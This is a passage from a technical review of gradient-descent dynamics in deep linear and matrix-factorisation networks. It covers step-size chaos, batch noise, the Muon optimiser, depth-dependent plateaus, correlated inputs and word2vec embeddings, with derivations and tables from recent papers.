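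Near the limit, the outcome becomes unpredictable. Every neighbourhood of a point on the boundary of the converging region, however small, contains starting points that lead to minima of arbitrarily large imbalance and others that lead to the saddle at the origin. The set of these starting points has zero volume, but the remaining ones in the neighbourhood still reach minima of every sharpness from the lowest possible value up to 2/η. Liang and Montúfar also show that the number of distinguishable paths grows at least as fast as 3ᵏ with the number of steps k, a standard sign of chaos. They attribute this growth to folding, in which one step of gradient descent stretches part of the weight space and lays it over itself three times.

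These results limit the claim that large steps favour balance. The range of stable minima shrinks towards the balanced one as η grows, but gradient descent started near the boundary does not favour the more balanced minima within that range. Raising the step size to just below the limit is therefore an unreliable way to obtain balanced weights.

Weight decay makes training less predictable near the boundary of the converging region. Without it, this boundary is smooth, apart from sets of zero volume. Liang and Montúfar proved that weight decay makes the boundary self-similar, and they estimated its fractal dimension as 1.249 in a two-weight example. Whether training converges then depends on minute details of the starting weights. Among the starts that converge, some reach the nearest global minimum and others the farthest. Steps below 4/(4μ + Q), where μ is the strength of the weight decay,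 avoid this problem and almost always lead to the nearest minimum.

In experiments with a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of small images, moderate step sizes gave a final sharpness close to 2/η. At larger step sizes, the final sharpness varied erratically over almost the whole range below 2/η. The theorems cover wider linear networks only when training starts from aligned weights, in which case each mode follows the two-weight equations.

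### What happens above the threshold

Moon (2026), in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, gives a geometric proof of convergence that also covers steps above the threshold. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that moves in one direction throughout training and so rules out endless wandering. Moon uses a family of nested ellipses instead of a single function. For λ = 1, the ellipse with label d, where d is between 0 and 2, is the curve

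d(x² + y²) − d²xy + d² − 4 = 0

and the left side is negative inside it. The ellipses shrink as d increases. If the weights lie on the ellipse with label d, then after one step the left side equals

η(d − η)(d² − 4)n²

This is negative if η < d < 2 and the error n is not zero, so each step moves the weights inside their current ellipse and raises their label. The label equals 8/Q, which connects the ellipses to the exact limit on the step size.

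As the label approaches 2, the ellipses close in on a segment of the line x = y. When η is below 1, training usually settles at a minimum before or on reaching this segment. When η is between 1 and 2, every minimum is unstable, and almost every start inside the ellipse with label η ends up on the segment. The weights become perfectly balanced but never fit the target. Up to η = √5 − 1, about 1.24, the output alternates between two values:

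(1 + η ± √((η − 1)(η + 3))) / (2η)

For η = 1.1, these are 1.25 and 0.66, and the loss alternates between 6% and 11% of its value at the origin. A loss curve may therefore level off because the step size is slightly too large, even with no saddle nearby.

Moon extends both results to one hidden neuron with many inputs and outputs if the target has only one mode. If the target has several modes of equal strength, the proof works only below the threshold, and simulations above it appeared to diverge. For modes of different strengths, the case that matters most for the order of learning, Moon constructs a candidate family of ellipsoids but has tested it only numerically.

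### A step size that works from every start

With the squared error, no fixed step size works for every start, because Q grows with the weights and 8/Q goes to zero. Gan (2026), in *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization*, shows that such a step size does exist for convex losses whose gradient with respect to the network's output matrix is bounded, including cross-entropy when it has a finite minimum. Each of these losses has a single step-size threshold below which the weights stay bounded and the loss converges from every start, for any number of hidden neurons.

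The proof begins with the imbalance of two scalar weights. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, one step gives

δ → (1 − η²g²)δ

For the squared error, g equals the error n, which can be arbitrarily large. If |g| never exceeds some bound G, any η below 1/G makes the imbalance shrink at every step. For matrices, the corresponding quantity can increase, so Gan adds correction terms to guarantee that the total decreases.

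The guarantee is weaker for the final weights than for the loss. Gan constructs a smooth, strictly convex loss for which the weights spiral forever even though the loss converges. The theorem also allows the loss to converge at a saddle. It is therefore a result about stability, and the squared-error results remain more informative about which minimum training reaches.

### Noise from small batches

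Stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient from a random batch of b examples. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, model it as gradient flow with added random motion. They assume white Gaussian inputs, a fresh batch at every step, balanced layers and aligned modes. For two layers, the strength s of a mode with target λ then follows

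ds = 2s(λ − s) dt + √D dB,  D = (4η/b) s² (2(λ − s)² + σ²)

apart from a small extra drift of order η/b. The first term is the logistic growth of gradient flow. B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, D sets how strongly the noise spreads the mode's strength, and σ measures random errors in the training labels.

Without label noise, D is zero when the mode is absent and when the network has learned it, and it peaks when the mode is at half strength. Corlouer and colleagues conclude that a peak in the diffusion along a mode signals that the network is about to finish learning it. In a two-layer network, though, the square root of D is exactly √(2η/b) times the growth rate 2s(λ − s), so the peak carries the same information as the growth rate. Label noise moves the peak later, for example to 60% of full strength when σ = 0.4λ, and removes it when σ exceeds λ/2.

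This proportionality also explains why the noise has little effect on the order of learning. To leading order, the noise moves a mode back and forth along its usual S-curve, as if time passed unevenly. After a time T, the random shift has a standard deviation of about √(2ηT/b). With η = 0.01 and b = 10, a mode that usually takes 4.6 units of time to reach half strength is typically early or late by about 0.1, which is too little to change the order of the modes when the target is well separated.

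In simulations of deeper linear networks, Corlouer and colleagues relaxed the assumptions of balance and alignment. The networks still learned the modes from strongest to weakest, and the diffusion along each mode still peaked before the network had fully learned it. But in one test, real stochastic gradient descent took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while the simulated equation took 30, so the continuous model is unreliable for timing. After training, the strength settles exactly at λ if there is no label noise. With label noise, it fluctuates around λ with a variance of about (η/b)σ²λ.

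### Does noise favour simpler solutions?

Other researchers give noise a larger role. As Corlouer and colleagues recount, Pesme and colleagues showed in 2021 that noise leads to sparser solutions in diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own chain of weights. Chen and colleagues argued in 2023 that noise pulls larger networks towards simpler subnetworks, in which some neurons vanish or duplicate others. Wang and Jacot found that the noise of stochastic gradient descent can lower the rank of a deep linear network but cannot raise it again. The equation for D is compatible with Wang and Jacot's result, since a mode at exactly zero receives no noise.

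By contrast, Vyas and colleagues trained convolutional networks and transformers on fresh data at each step and switched from high to low noise partway through. The networks then converged to the same solution as those trained with low noise from the start, which suggests that noise mostly slows progress along a path gradient descent would take anyway.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of problem. With white inputs and a fully visible target, a wide enough network has only one best function to learn, so noise can change the timing of learning but not the result. In the sparse regression problems that Pesme and colleagues studied, many functions fit the training data perfectly, and noise can influence which one the network learns. The findings of Corlouer and colleagues therefore don't refute the argument that noise biases networks towards simple functions.

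Noise can change the weights even when the function they represent stays fixed. The imbalance δ also follows the rule δ → (1 − η²g²)δ when gradients are noisy, with g computed from the batch. Label noise keeps g away from zero after the network has fitted the target, so the imbalance continues to decay. If g has a typical size of 0.1 and η = 0.1, the imbalance halves about every 7,000 steps. For two scalar weights, this decay is enough to explain how label noise can slowly turn a lazy network into a balanced one.

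### Muon and constant speed

Optimisers that rescale the gradient change the path more radically. In the informal tests on S-curves, Adam left most of the behaviour intact. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the order in which modes grow. It splits the gradient of each weight matrix into singular modes and sets all their singular values to one, so a weak direction in the gradient moves the weights as fast as a strong one. Developers have used it to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Theorists usually leave out Muon's momentum (a running average of past gradients) and the approximation it uses to save computation. The simplified method is called spectral descent, or spectral flow in the limit of small steps.

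For a single neuron, the weight matrix has only one column, so setting its singular value to one means rescaling the gradient to length one. The neuron moves at constant speed. With one tied weight starting near zero,

a(t) ≈ t,  s(t) ≈ t²

until the strength s reaches λ at t = √λ. The plateau disappears because it came from the gradient being small near the origin, and the initialisation scale hardly matters any more.

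A tied neuron with several components follows exactly the same path through weight space as under gradient flow, but at a different speed. It still ends at the strongest mode from almost every start. The run that earlier paused at the weaker mode still passes close to that saddle, but the whole run now takes about 2.9 units of time instead of about 12.

The order of learning changes when several neurons can grow along different modes at once. From a small aligned start, all strengths rise together as t², and each stops when it reaches its own target. For eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1:

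| t | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.42 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Here the weakest mode finishes first and the loss has no plateaus, whereas under gradient flow the strongest mode finished first and the loss fell in steps. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, prove the general version for aligned starts and credit Vasudeva and colleagues with the main result. Stopping early no longer gives a low-rank approximation, because every mode is present from the beginning. With finite steps, the weights keep jumping around the target unless the step size falls, because the updates do not shrink with the gradient. Dragutinović and colleagues saw such oscillations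 in their simulations.

With Muon, weights that start small still tend to end up balanced. When two positive weights are below their target, both grow at speed one, so their difference stays as small as it was at the start. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, tested this for matrices and included the features that the theory omits. In every setting but one, the final imbalance went to zero as the initialisation scale did. The exception was noisy gradients with a non-square target, where the imbalance stayed large however small the initial weights were. The shape of each weight matrix determines its signal-to-noise ratio, so the same amount of noise affects the two layers differently.

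### What losing the order costs

Learning modes from strongest to weakest makes a network fit simple functions before complex ones. Dragutinović and colleagues designed three experiments to see what happens without this bias.

In the first experiment, a convolutional network classified handwritten digits, and each training image also contained a bright pixel whose position revealed the correct label. The network trained with Muon began to use the pixel early, while the one trained with stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit for much longer. At its best point in training, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent was also more accurate than the Muon network on images without the pixel. Making the pixel brighter reversed the result, because the pixel was then the stronger feature and stochastic gradient descent learned it first. Learning strong features first therefore helps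 only if those features generalise.

The second experiment used linear layers. Seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 differently, and seven output channels all had to produce the same four vectors. Training covered only two output channels for each source. Stochastic gradient descent and spectral descent both fitted the training pairs perfectly, but only the network trained with stochastic gradient descent gave correct answers for the unseen pairs. Its shared hidden layer had a rank of about 4, as the task requires. The network trained with spectral descent had a much higher rank and memorised the training pairs separately. The task is similar to matrix completion, where adding modes one at a time also helped to predict the missing entries.

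In the third, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. It handled steps of −2 almost as well as steps of 2 when trained with stochastic gradient descent, but did poorly on steps of −2 when trained with Muon.

These tasks are small, and they deliberately exclude the data that would reveal a failure to find the common rule. They show that faster training can change what a network learns, but not how often this happens in large models. Dragutinović and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with plain stochastic gradient descent, so it is not a ready alternative.

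### Small batches bring back part of the order

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, ask why Muon works so well in practice if it lacks this bias. Their answer is that practical training uses noisy gradients. In the aligned linear model, spectral descent keeps only the sign of the gradient for each mode. Suppose that the true value is g and that batch noise adds a Gaussian error with standard deviation ω. The sign of the sum is then sometimes wrong, and its average is

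erf(g/(√2 ω)) ≈ √(2/π) · g/ω  for small g/ω

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. When noise dominates, the average update is therefore proportional to the gradient again, and strong modes grow faster than weak ones. The same holds for symmetric noise with very heavy tails, because the sign limits the effect of any extreme value.

Jacobs and Burkholz let the variance of the noise be proportional to the loss. For strong noise, and with time rescaled equally for all modes, the strength follows

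ds/dt = √s (λ − s)

From a start near zero, a mode's strength is s = λ tanh²(√λ t/2), which reaches half its final value at t ≈ 1.76/√λ. The strongest mode is again learned first, but the modes are much less separated in time than under gradient flow. With eigenvalues 4 and 1, the weaker mode is already at 17% of its full strength when the stronger one reaches half. Smaller initial weights do not separate them further, because the growth factor √s lets every mode leave the origin quickly. In simulations of low-rank reconstruction with small batches, the delays were longer than this formula predicts. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that real batch noise has a low-rank structure that their model leaves out.

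Their tests on larger models showed the same trend. Vision transformers trained with Muon had a lower effective rank when the batches were smaller, and in one part of the attention mechanism the effective rank rose by about 42% from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, the effect was tiny. Quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by 0.6% at a fixed learning rate, and by 0.3% when the learning rate grew with the batch. Because the number of training tokens was fixed, the larger batches also came with a quarter as many updates, so even this difference is hard to attribute to noise alone.

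In the routing experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, spectral descent memorised the training pairs even though it was trained in batches, which is evidence that small batches are not always enough to restore the order. This is consistent with the theory, in which noise restores the order only where it is large compared with the gradient, but neither paper measured the ratio of noise to gradient in the other's task.

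## Greater depth and correlated inputs

The exact solutions so far have mostly relied on two layers and white inputs. With more layers, an aligned mode still follows one simple equation, but the plateau can become hundreds of times longer. Correlated inputs are harder because they make the modes affect one another.

### How depth lengthens the wait

Take a linear network with N weight layers and follow one mode with target strength λ. Suppose the mode is aligned across the layers and the layers are balanced, so that each layer contributes the same weight a. The loss is ½(λ − a^N)², and gradient flow gives

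da/dt = a^(N−1)(λ − a^N)

Near the origin, this is approximately da/dt = λa^(N−1). For two layers, a grows exponentially from its starting value a₀ and reaches a size of about one after ln(1/a₀)/λ. For three or more layers, dividing by a^(N−1) and integrating gives

1/a^(N−2) = 1/a₀^(N−2) − (N−2)λt

The right side reaches zero at

t ≈ 1/((N−2)λa₀^(N−2))

and the weight leaves the neighbourhood of the origin shortly before then. With λ = 1 and a₀ = 0.01, the wait is about 4.6 units of time for two layers, 100 for three and 5,000 for four. The full equation gives nearly the same times:

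| | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to half strength, a₀ = 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 5,000 |
| Time to half strength, a₀ = 0.1 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 50 |
| Time to half strength, a₀ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Growth from 10% to 90% of full strength | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The difference comes from the shape of the saddle at the origin. Near the origin, the loss is lower than its value there by about λa^N, which is quadratic in a for two layers but quartic for four. With more than two layers, as Jacot and colleagues point out, the saddle has no downward curvature, so the weights move far more slowly at first.

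The drop looks sharper in deeper networks mainly because the wait is so much longer. The last row of the table shrinks only slightly, but growth from 10% to 90% takes about half as long as the wait for two layers and less than a thousandth as long for four (with a₀ = 0.01). The strength s = a^N follows

ds/dt = N s^(2−2/N)(λ − s)

which Saxe and colleagues derived for any depth. In a two-layer network, the relative growth rate of a small s is constant. In deeper networks it rises with s, so growth is faster than exponential.

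For more than two layers, we can still integrate this equation exactly, but the result generally gives the time as a function of the strength, with no simple formula for the strength at a given time. The Riccati equation for the whole output matrix, which also covered unaligned starts, holds only for two layers.

Greater depth also spreads out the times at which a network learns its modes. The earlier two-layer network, with eigenvalues 2.2, 2 and 1.8, needed extremely small initial weights to learn the modes one after another. With three aligned layers and initial weights of 0.01, the network learns them at about t = 45, 50 and 56, and each mode grows from 10% to 90% in less than one unit of time. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that extra layers strengthen the bias toward low rank.

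The theory is less complete for random starts. Jacot and colleagues showed that a network with two or three layers and tiny random weights leaves the origin along a single neuron's path with probability one. For more layers, they could guarantee a probability of only one half, because they could not rule out that training gets stuck at the origin or at saddles connected to it. They conjecture that the probability is one at every depth.

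### How to shorten the wait

The simplest remedy is to start with larger weights. With a₀ = 0.5, the four-layer network needs only 1.6 units of time. Very deep networks need weights close to one, because the product of many smaller weights is tiny. For 99 layers, even a starting strength of 0.001 requires each weight to be about 0.93.

If the starting strength is fixed and the weights are adjusted to match, adding layers increases the number of training steps surprisingly little. Saxe and colleagues found that this number approaches a finite limit as N grows, even though the step size has to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They trained linear networks with up to about a hundred layers on images of handwritten digits, starting from aligned weights with a mode strength of 0.001, and the learning times levelled off as predicted. The remaining delay is inversely proportional to the starting strength,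 so a small starting strength slows learning.

Deep linear networks can learn slowly even when their random initial weights have the right average size. Independent Gaussian weights can preserve the length of a typical vector in every layer, but the product of many such matrices has a few very large singular values and many near zero. Modes that depend on the near-zero values learn slowly. Saxe and colleagues found that learning time grew with depth for Gaussian weights but not for random orthogonal matrices, whose product has all singular values equal to one.

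Rawal and DeWeese (2026) show in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that the number of small layers, not the total number of layers, determines the wait, so enlarging only some of the layers can shorten it. If two of the four layers in the example start at 1 instead of 0.01, the time to half strength falls from 5,000 to about 4.2. They proved the corresponding scaling law for networks with one output and smooth activation functions, provided that the small layers come first and the output correlates with the inputs.

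Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, have a similar effect because each layer starts near the identity matrix. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) analysed deep linear networks with residual connections in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*. They found that if the learned part of each layer is divided by the square root of the depth, training approaches a well-defined limit as depth grows and the best step size hardly changes. Without this scaling, the best step size shifted by several orders of magnitude.

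### When depth speeds up learning

Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, asked in October 2026 how fast the loss falls once the network has left the origin. Their networks have one output and are trained by gradient flow on unlimited data. The inputs are uncorrelated but have unequal variances: the variance of input i is proportional to i^(−k), and its coefficient in the target is proportional to i^(−m). The difficulty of the task depends on the exponent

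p = (k + 2m − 1)/k

A smaller p means that low-variance inputs, which a network learns slowly, account for more of the output. Tasks with p below 1 count as difficult. In these tasks, the squared length of the target vector grows without limit as more inputs are added.

After the escape, the loss falls as a power of time. For N layers it is proportional to

- t^(−pN/(1+p(N−1))) if p < 1
- t^(−1)(ln t)^(−(N−1)/N) if p = 1
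- t^(−p) if p > 1

Depth therefore improves the exponent only for difficult tasks. For p = 0.4:

| Layers | Exponent | Factor by which time must grow to cut the loss tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 316 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 56 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 24 |
| Limit of many layers | 1 | 10 |

The gain comes from the growth of the weights. Let θ be the vector of coefficients that the network computes. If the layers are nearly balanced, each has size ‖θ‖^(1/N), and learning in every direction speeds up by a factor of about ‖θ‖^(2(N−1)/N). Watanabe and colleagues define a rescaled time τ that runs faster by this factor. In this time, an input is learned once τ exceeds about one over its variance, and the loss falls as τ^(−p) at every depth. On difficult tasks ‖θ‖² keeps growing, as τ^(1−p), because the network keeps finding more of the target. This gives

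dτ/dt ∝ τ^((1−p)(N−1)/N)

and solving for τ produces the first exponent in the list. On easy tasks ‖θ‖ levels off, so the speed-up is only a constant factor.

Bordelon and Pehlevan had instead concluded that, for difficult tasks, the exponent is 2p/(1+p) at every depth, which equals the new formula for two layers. According to Watanabe and colleagues, the earlier argument applied the two-layer relation between weight size and learning speed to deeper networks. The derivation above supports this explanation, since that relation depends on N. They add that the two analyses use different settings and are not directly comparable.

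The result is consistent with the longer plateau, because t in these power laws is measured from the escape. As derived above, the time to escape is logarithmic in the starting scale for two layers and a power of it for more. A deeper network therefore starts learning later but can overtake a shallower one. As a rough illustration, take p = 0.4, power laws with a constant of one, and waits of 4.6, 100 and 5,000 for two, three and four layers. Counting from the start of training, three layers would overtake two at a time of around 190, and four would overtake two at around 5,900.

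Ordinary initial weights remove most of the wait. Watanabe and colleagues prove that difficult tasks keep the same exponents with these weights if the input dimension is large enough. The advantage is harder to see in networks of realistic size. Each layer's size grows only as the Nth root of ‖θ‖, so deeper networks need more dimensions before their weights clearly outgrow their starting values. In simulations with ordinary initial weights, the measured exponents approached the predicted ones as the dimension increased, but more slowly for deeper networks.

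As predicted, deeper linear networks reduced the loss faster on a regression task built from CIFAR-5M images, with p of about 0.48, and the loss curves for different depths nearly coincided when plotted against τ. In ReLU networks, depth helped late in training at p = 0.6 but gave no consistent advantage at p = 1.4. The separation was weaker than in linear networks.

### Correlated inputs

The inputs in that analysis have unequal variances, but with white inputs two matrices coincide that are generally different. Let C = Σxxᵀ be the matrix of input correlations, still with M = Σyxᵀ. The two-layer flow becomes

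dU/dt = (M − UVᵀC)V,  dV/dt = (M − UVᵀC)ᵀU

The network now has to learn MC⁻¹, the best linear function, but near the origin only M drives the weights.

If the input directions of M are also eigenvectors of C, aligned modes still evolve separately. A balanced mode with correlation m and input variance c follows

ds/dt = 2s(m − cs)

This is again a logistic curve, which rises at rate 2m and ends at m/c. Directions with larger m are learned sooner, so the order of learning can differ from the order of the final strengths m/c. Saxe and colleagues found that the handwritten digits they used approximately satisfy the shared-directions condition.

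In general the directions differ. Suppose that two inputs each have variance 1 and covariance 0.8, and that the output simply equals the first input. There are then three relevant directions:

- The target is β = (1, 0).
- The input-output correlation is Cβ = (1, 0.8), at 39 degrees to the target.
- The eigenvectors of C point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with variances 1.8 and 0.2.

The second input has no effect on the output but correlates with it, so a network with small initial weights at first learns to use both inputs. If the layers are balanced, the coefficient of the second input rises to about 0.37 before falling back to zero. At this peak, the loss is down to 6% of its starting value, although the coefficient of the first input is only 0.59. Learning then slows, and close to the end the remaining error shrinks at a rate of 0.26, whereas with white inputs the slowest rate would be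 1.

Rawal and DeWeese give a general formula for how much of the loss a linear function along Cβ can remove:

(βᵀC²β)² / ((βᵀCβ)(βᵀC³β))

This is 92% in the example, and it is 100% only if β is an eigenvector of C. The first drop in the loss can therefore be large even when the learned function is substantially wrong.

With several outputs, the term UVᵀC also carries errors from one mode of M to another. What the network has learned so far changes which direction is strongest in the remaining error, and so which direction grows next. The order of learning can then depend on the path of the weights, so we can't predict it from the singular values of M.

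### One dominant input direction

Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, published a detailed analysis of a simple case in January. The inputs have the same variance in every direction except one, the *spike*:

C = σ²(I + ρμμᵀ)

Here μ is a unit vector along the spike, σ² is the variance in the other directions, and ρ measures the extra variance along μ. The target β is also a unit vector, and A = μᵀβ measures its alignment with the spike. The two-input example has this form, with σ² = 0.2, ρ = 8 and A = 0.71.

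From a small start, a two-layer network with one output learns in two phases. First the weights grow along Cβ, following the same S-curve as with white inputs. Then they turn towards β. Let w₁ be the component of the input weights along Cβ, let w₂ be the component perpendicular to it in the plane of Cβ and β, and let w² = w₁² + w₂². In the limit of small initial weights,

dw₁/dt = ‖Cβ‖w − (κ₁w₁ − νw₂)w²

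dw₂/dt = (νw₁ − κ₂w₂)w²

where κ₁ and κ₂ are the input variances along the two directions and ν measures the coupling between them. Only the first component grows directly from the input-output correlation. The second starts to grow once w₁ has become large, and only if ν is not zero. The coupling vanishes if there is no spike or if the target is exactly parallel or perpendicular to it, and the second phase then disappears.

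The first phase still has an explicit S-curve solution, but the coupled equations have no known closed-form solution. Watanabe and colleagues instead bound the length of the second phase, which is governed by 1/κ₂. A stronger spike or closer alignment speeds up the first phase, but closer alignment also slows the second because it reduces κ₂.

In a simulation of a network with 30 inputs, ρ = 20 and A = 0.3, the loss stayed on a plateau, dropped sharply and then declined smoothly. The weights closely followed the two equations. For these values, Cβ is 64 degrees away from the target, so the weights still had a long way to turn after the sharp drop.

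The paper also derives the error on new data when there are fewer training examples than input dimensions. If γ > 1 is the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, the expected squared error in the limit of large dimension is

σ²(1 − 1/γ)[1 − A²(1 − (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ/γ)²)]

To compare tasks, we can divide this error by the variance of the output, σ²(1 + ρA²). With γ = 3 and ρ = 20, the relative error is 67% if the target is perpendicular to the spike, 9% for A = 0.5 and 1% for A = 1. A spike aligned with the target always lowers the relative error, but it can raise the absolute error because it also makes the output vary more. With γ = 3 and A above zero, the spike raises the absolute error for any ρ between 0 and 3.

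The equations for the two phases assume unlimited data, whereas the error formula assumes scarce data. The formula also covers only the end of training, when the network reaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, so it doesn't show how the error on new data changes between the phases.

### Explicit solutions from random starts

Most of the solutions above assume aligned, balanced or very small initial weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan avoid these assumptions by averaging over random weights and random training data in the limit of large networks. They obtain a closed set of equations that applies at any depth and accounts for limited width and data. The equations must be solved numerically, which takes more computation as depth and the number of training steps increase.

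Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, found an explicit formula for one model with ordinary Gaussian initial weights. They expanded the average loss in powers of time and represented the terms with diagrams like those physicists use for particle interactions. In the limit of large networks, only some of the diagrams matter, and in certain cases they can be summed.

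The solved matrix model has two tied layers with r neurons, and its target is the d-by-d identity matrix. Let y = r/d, let z be d times the variance of the initial weights, and let E = exp(2t). The average loss is then

L/L(origin) = 1 − 2zE·h(q) + z²E²·h′(q),  q = z(1 − E)

h(q) = (1 − (1 + y)q − √(1 − 2(1 + y)q + (1 − y)²q²)) / (2q²)

where h′ is the derivative of h. The formula holds for any initialisation scale. It ends at 1 − y if there are fewer neurons than dimensions and at zero otherwise, as it should. It also implies that spare neurons speed up the end of training. With exactly d neurons the loss eventually falls as exp(−t), because some directions start with almost no weight, whereas with 2d neurons it falls as exp(−4t).

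Yarotsky and colleagues have not proved that summing the series is valid in general, but the formula closely matched simulations with d = 512. The Riccati solution also supports the formula. For the identity target, each eigenvalue of the output evolves separately, so averaging the loss requires only the distribution of the initial eigenvalues.

This simplicity requires every mode of the target to be equally strong. The model still has a plateau at the origin, but it does not learn the modes in sequence, and its loss does not fall in a staircase. Yarotsky and colleagues expect the method to extend to targets with two different eigenvalues, where the stronger mode should grow first.

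They also studied models in which each term is a product of more than two weights, as in a deeper network. When the target is negligible compared with the initial output, the loss for an even number ν of tied factors falls as t^(−ν/(ν−1)). Setting λ = 0 and N = ν in the equation for a single aligned mode gives the same exponent. For four factors and an identity target, their explicit solution so far covers only gradient ascent, which runs learning backwards.

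## Do larger networks learn in the same way?

The exact solutions so far describe networks that can only compute linear functions. Researchers study these networks because a solution shows which part of the training equations produces a plateau or a drop in the loss. They can then look for the same mechanism in networks that nobody can solve. Sometimes they find it, but sometimes a nonlinear network produces a similar loss curve for a different reason, or learns without stages.

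### The case for solvable models

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solve exactly to build intuition for systems they can't solve. They argue that complexity is the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning. We know the update rule exactly and can record every weight and gradient, but too many of them interact. A solvable model removes most of the interactions. In their reading, deep linear networks repeatedly show a greedy bias towards low rank, which small initial weights, extra layers, noisy batches and weight decay all strengthen.

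They call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics", and they want it to make numerical predictions and specify where it fails. They concede that developers found most current training methods by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in developers' daily work. They also acknowledge that the existing nonlinear toy models each describe one aspect of learning, and that no common framework connects them.

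Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Position*, that new studies should treat the multiplication of layers as more important than the activation functions "until its limits are fully explored". They start from the feedback in the equations for two scalar weights, where the size of each weight sets how fast the other changes. They use this feedback to explain the sudden appearance of new abilities in language models, the lazy and rich regimes, and *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises.

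*Neural collapse* is another of their examples. When a network has learned to sort images into ten classes, the activity in its last hidden layer clusters around ten directions, one per class, even if the layer has hundreds of neurons. A common model treats this activity as a freely adjustable matrix V. The network's output is then the product of V and the output weights U, as in a shallow linear network. If the layers are balanced, VᵀV = UᵀU, so V and U have the same rank. U has only ten rows, one per class, so the hidden activity can span at most ten directions.

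The argument needs no activation function, but it assumes that the earlier layers can produce whatever activity the last layer requires, so it doesn't explain how they learned to separate the classes. A derivation like this shows that multiplying layers is enough to produce a phenomenon. To show that multiplying layers causes the phenomenon in a particular network, we need to test predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

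### Word embeddings from Wikipedia

The most detailed test on real text uses word2vec, the word-vector method mentioned under silent alignment. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that study, identifies the matrix that word2vec approximately fits.

Word2vec trains the scalar product p of the vectors for each pair of words. For small p, and up to constants, a pair of neighbouring words in the text contributes p²/4 − p to the loss, and a randomly drawn pair contributes p²/4 + p. Weighting these by how often each pair occurs and completing the square gives a multiple of (p − M)² for every pair. If the word pairs are reweighted so that this multiple is a constant g, the total is, up to a constant,

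L(W) = (g/4)‖M − WWᵀ‖²

This is the loss of the tied model. The rows of W are the word vectors, and its columns play the role of the hidden neurons. With equal weights on neighbouring and random pairs, the entry of M for two words that occur together ρ times as often as chance is 2(ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1). The full word2vec loss has a different target, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which in this case is ln ρ:

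| Frequency relative to chance, ρ | Entry of M | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −∞ |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 4.61 |

The two targets nearly agree for ordinary pairs but differ for extreme ones. A model with too few dimensions can't fit every pair exactly, and a least-squares fit to PMI uses most of the model's capacity on pairs that almost never occur together.

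Karkada and colleagues trained both versions on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. They then tested the vectors on analogies such as "France is to Paris as Japan is to what?":

| Method | Analogies solved |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Gradient descent on the approximate loss | 65.1% |
| Direct factorisation of M, without training | 66.3% |
| Direct factorisation of PMI, negative entries set to zero | 50.6% |
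| Direct factorisation of PMI | 8.4% |

In both trained models, the three strongest modes correspond to personal names, government and geography. By the hundredth mode, the nearest words no longer suggest a topic. The singular values of the approximate model rose one after another and stayed close to the predicted S-curves, even though the experiment used small batches, finite steps and fairly large initial weights. In word2vec itself, the modes mixed slightly as they grew.

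This is good evidence that the theory of matrix factorisation can describe training on natural data. It is weaker evidence about nonlinear networks, because word2vec is itself a two-layer linear network. The study tests whether the theory still holds with a different loss, real word statistics and noisy gradients. Its analysis also depends on the constant weighting of word pairs, which the recommended word2vec settings only approximate. Without constant weighting, the modes no longer evolve separately, and no general solution is known. The derivation for random initial weights drops some small terms without rigorously bounding them.

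Tying the layers also rules out modes with negative eigenvalues. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) states that with separate matrices for the two words of a pair, the vectors reflect both positive and negative modes, each according to the magnitude of its eigenvalue.

Researchers have also applied the same mathematics to models of next-token prediction, the task language models are trained on. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses the closed-form solution of Saxe and colleagues. That solution requires squared error, but language models are normally trained with cross-entropy.

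### Effective units

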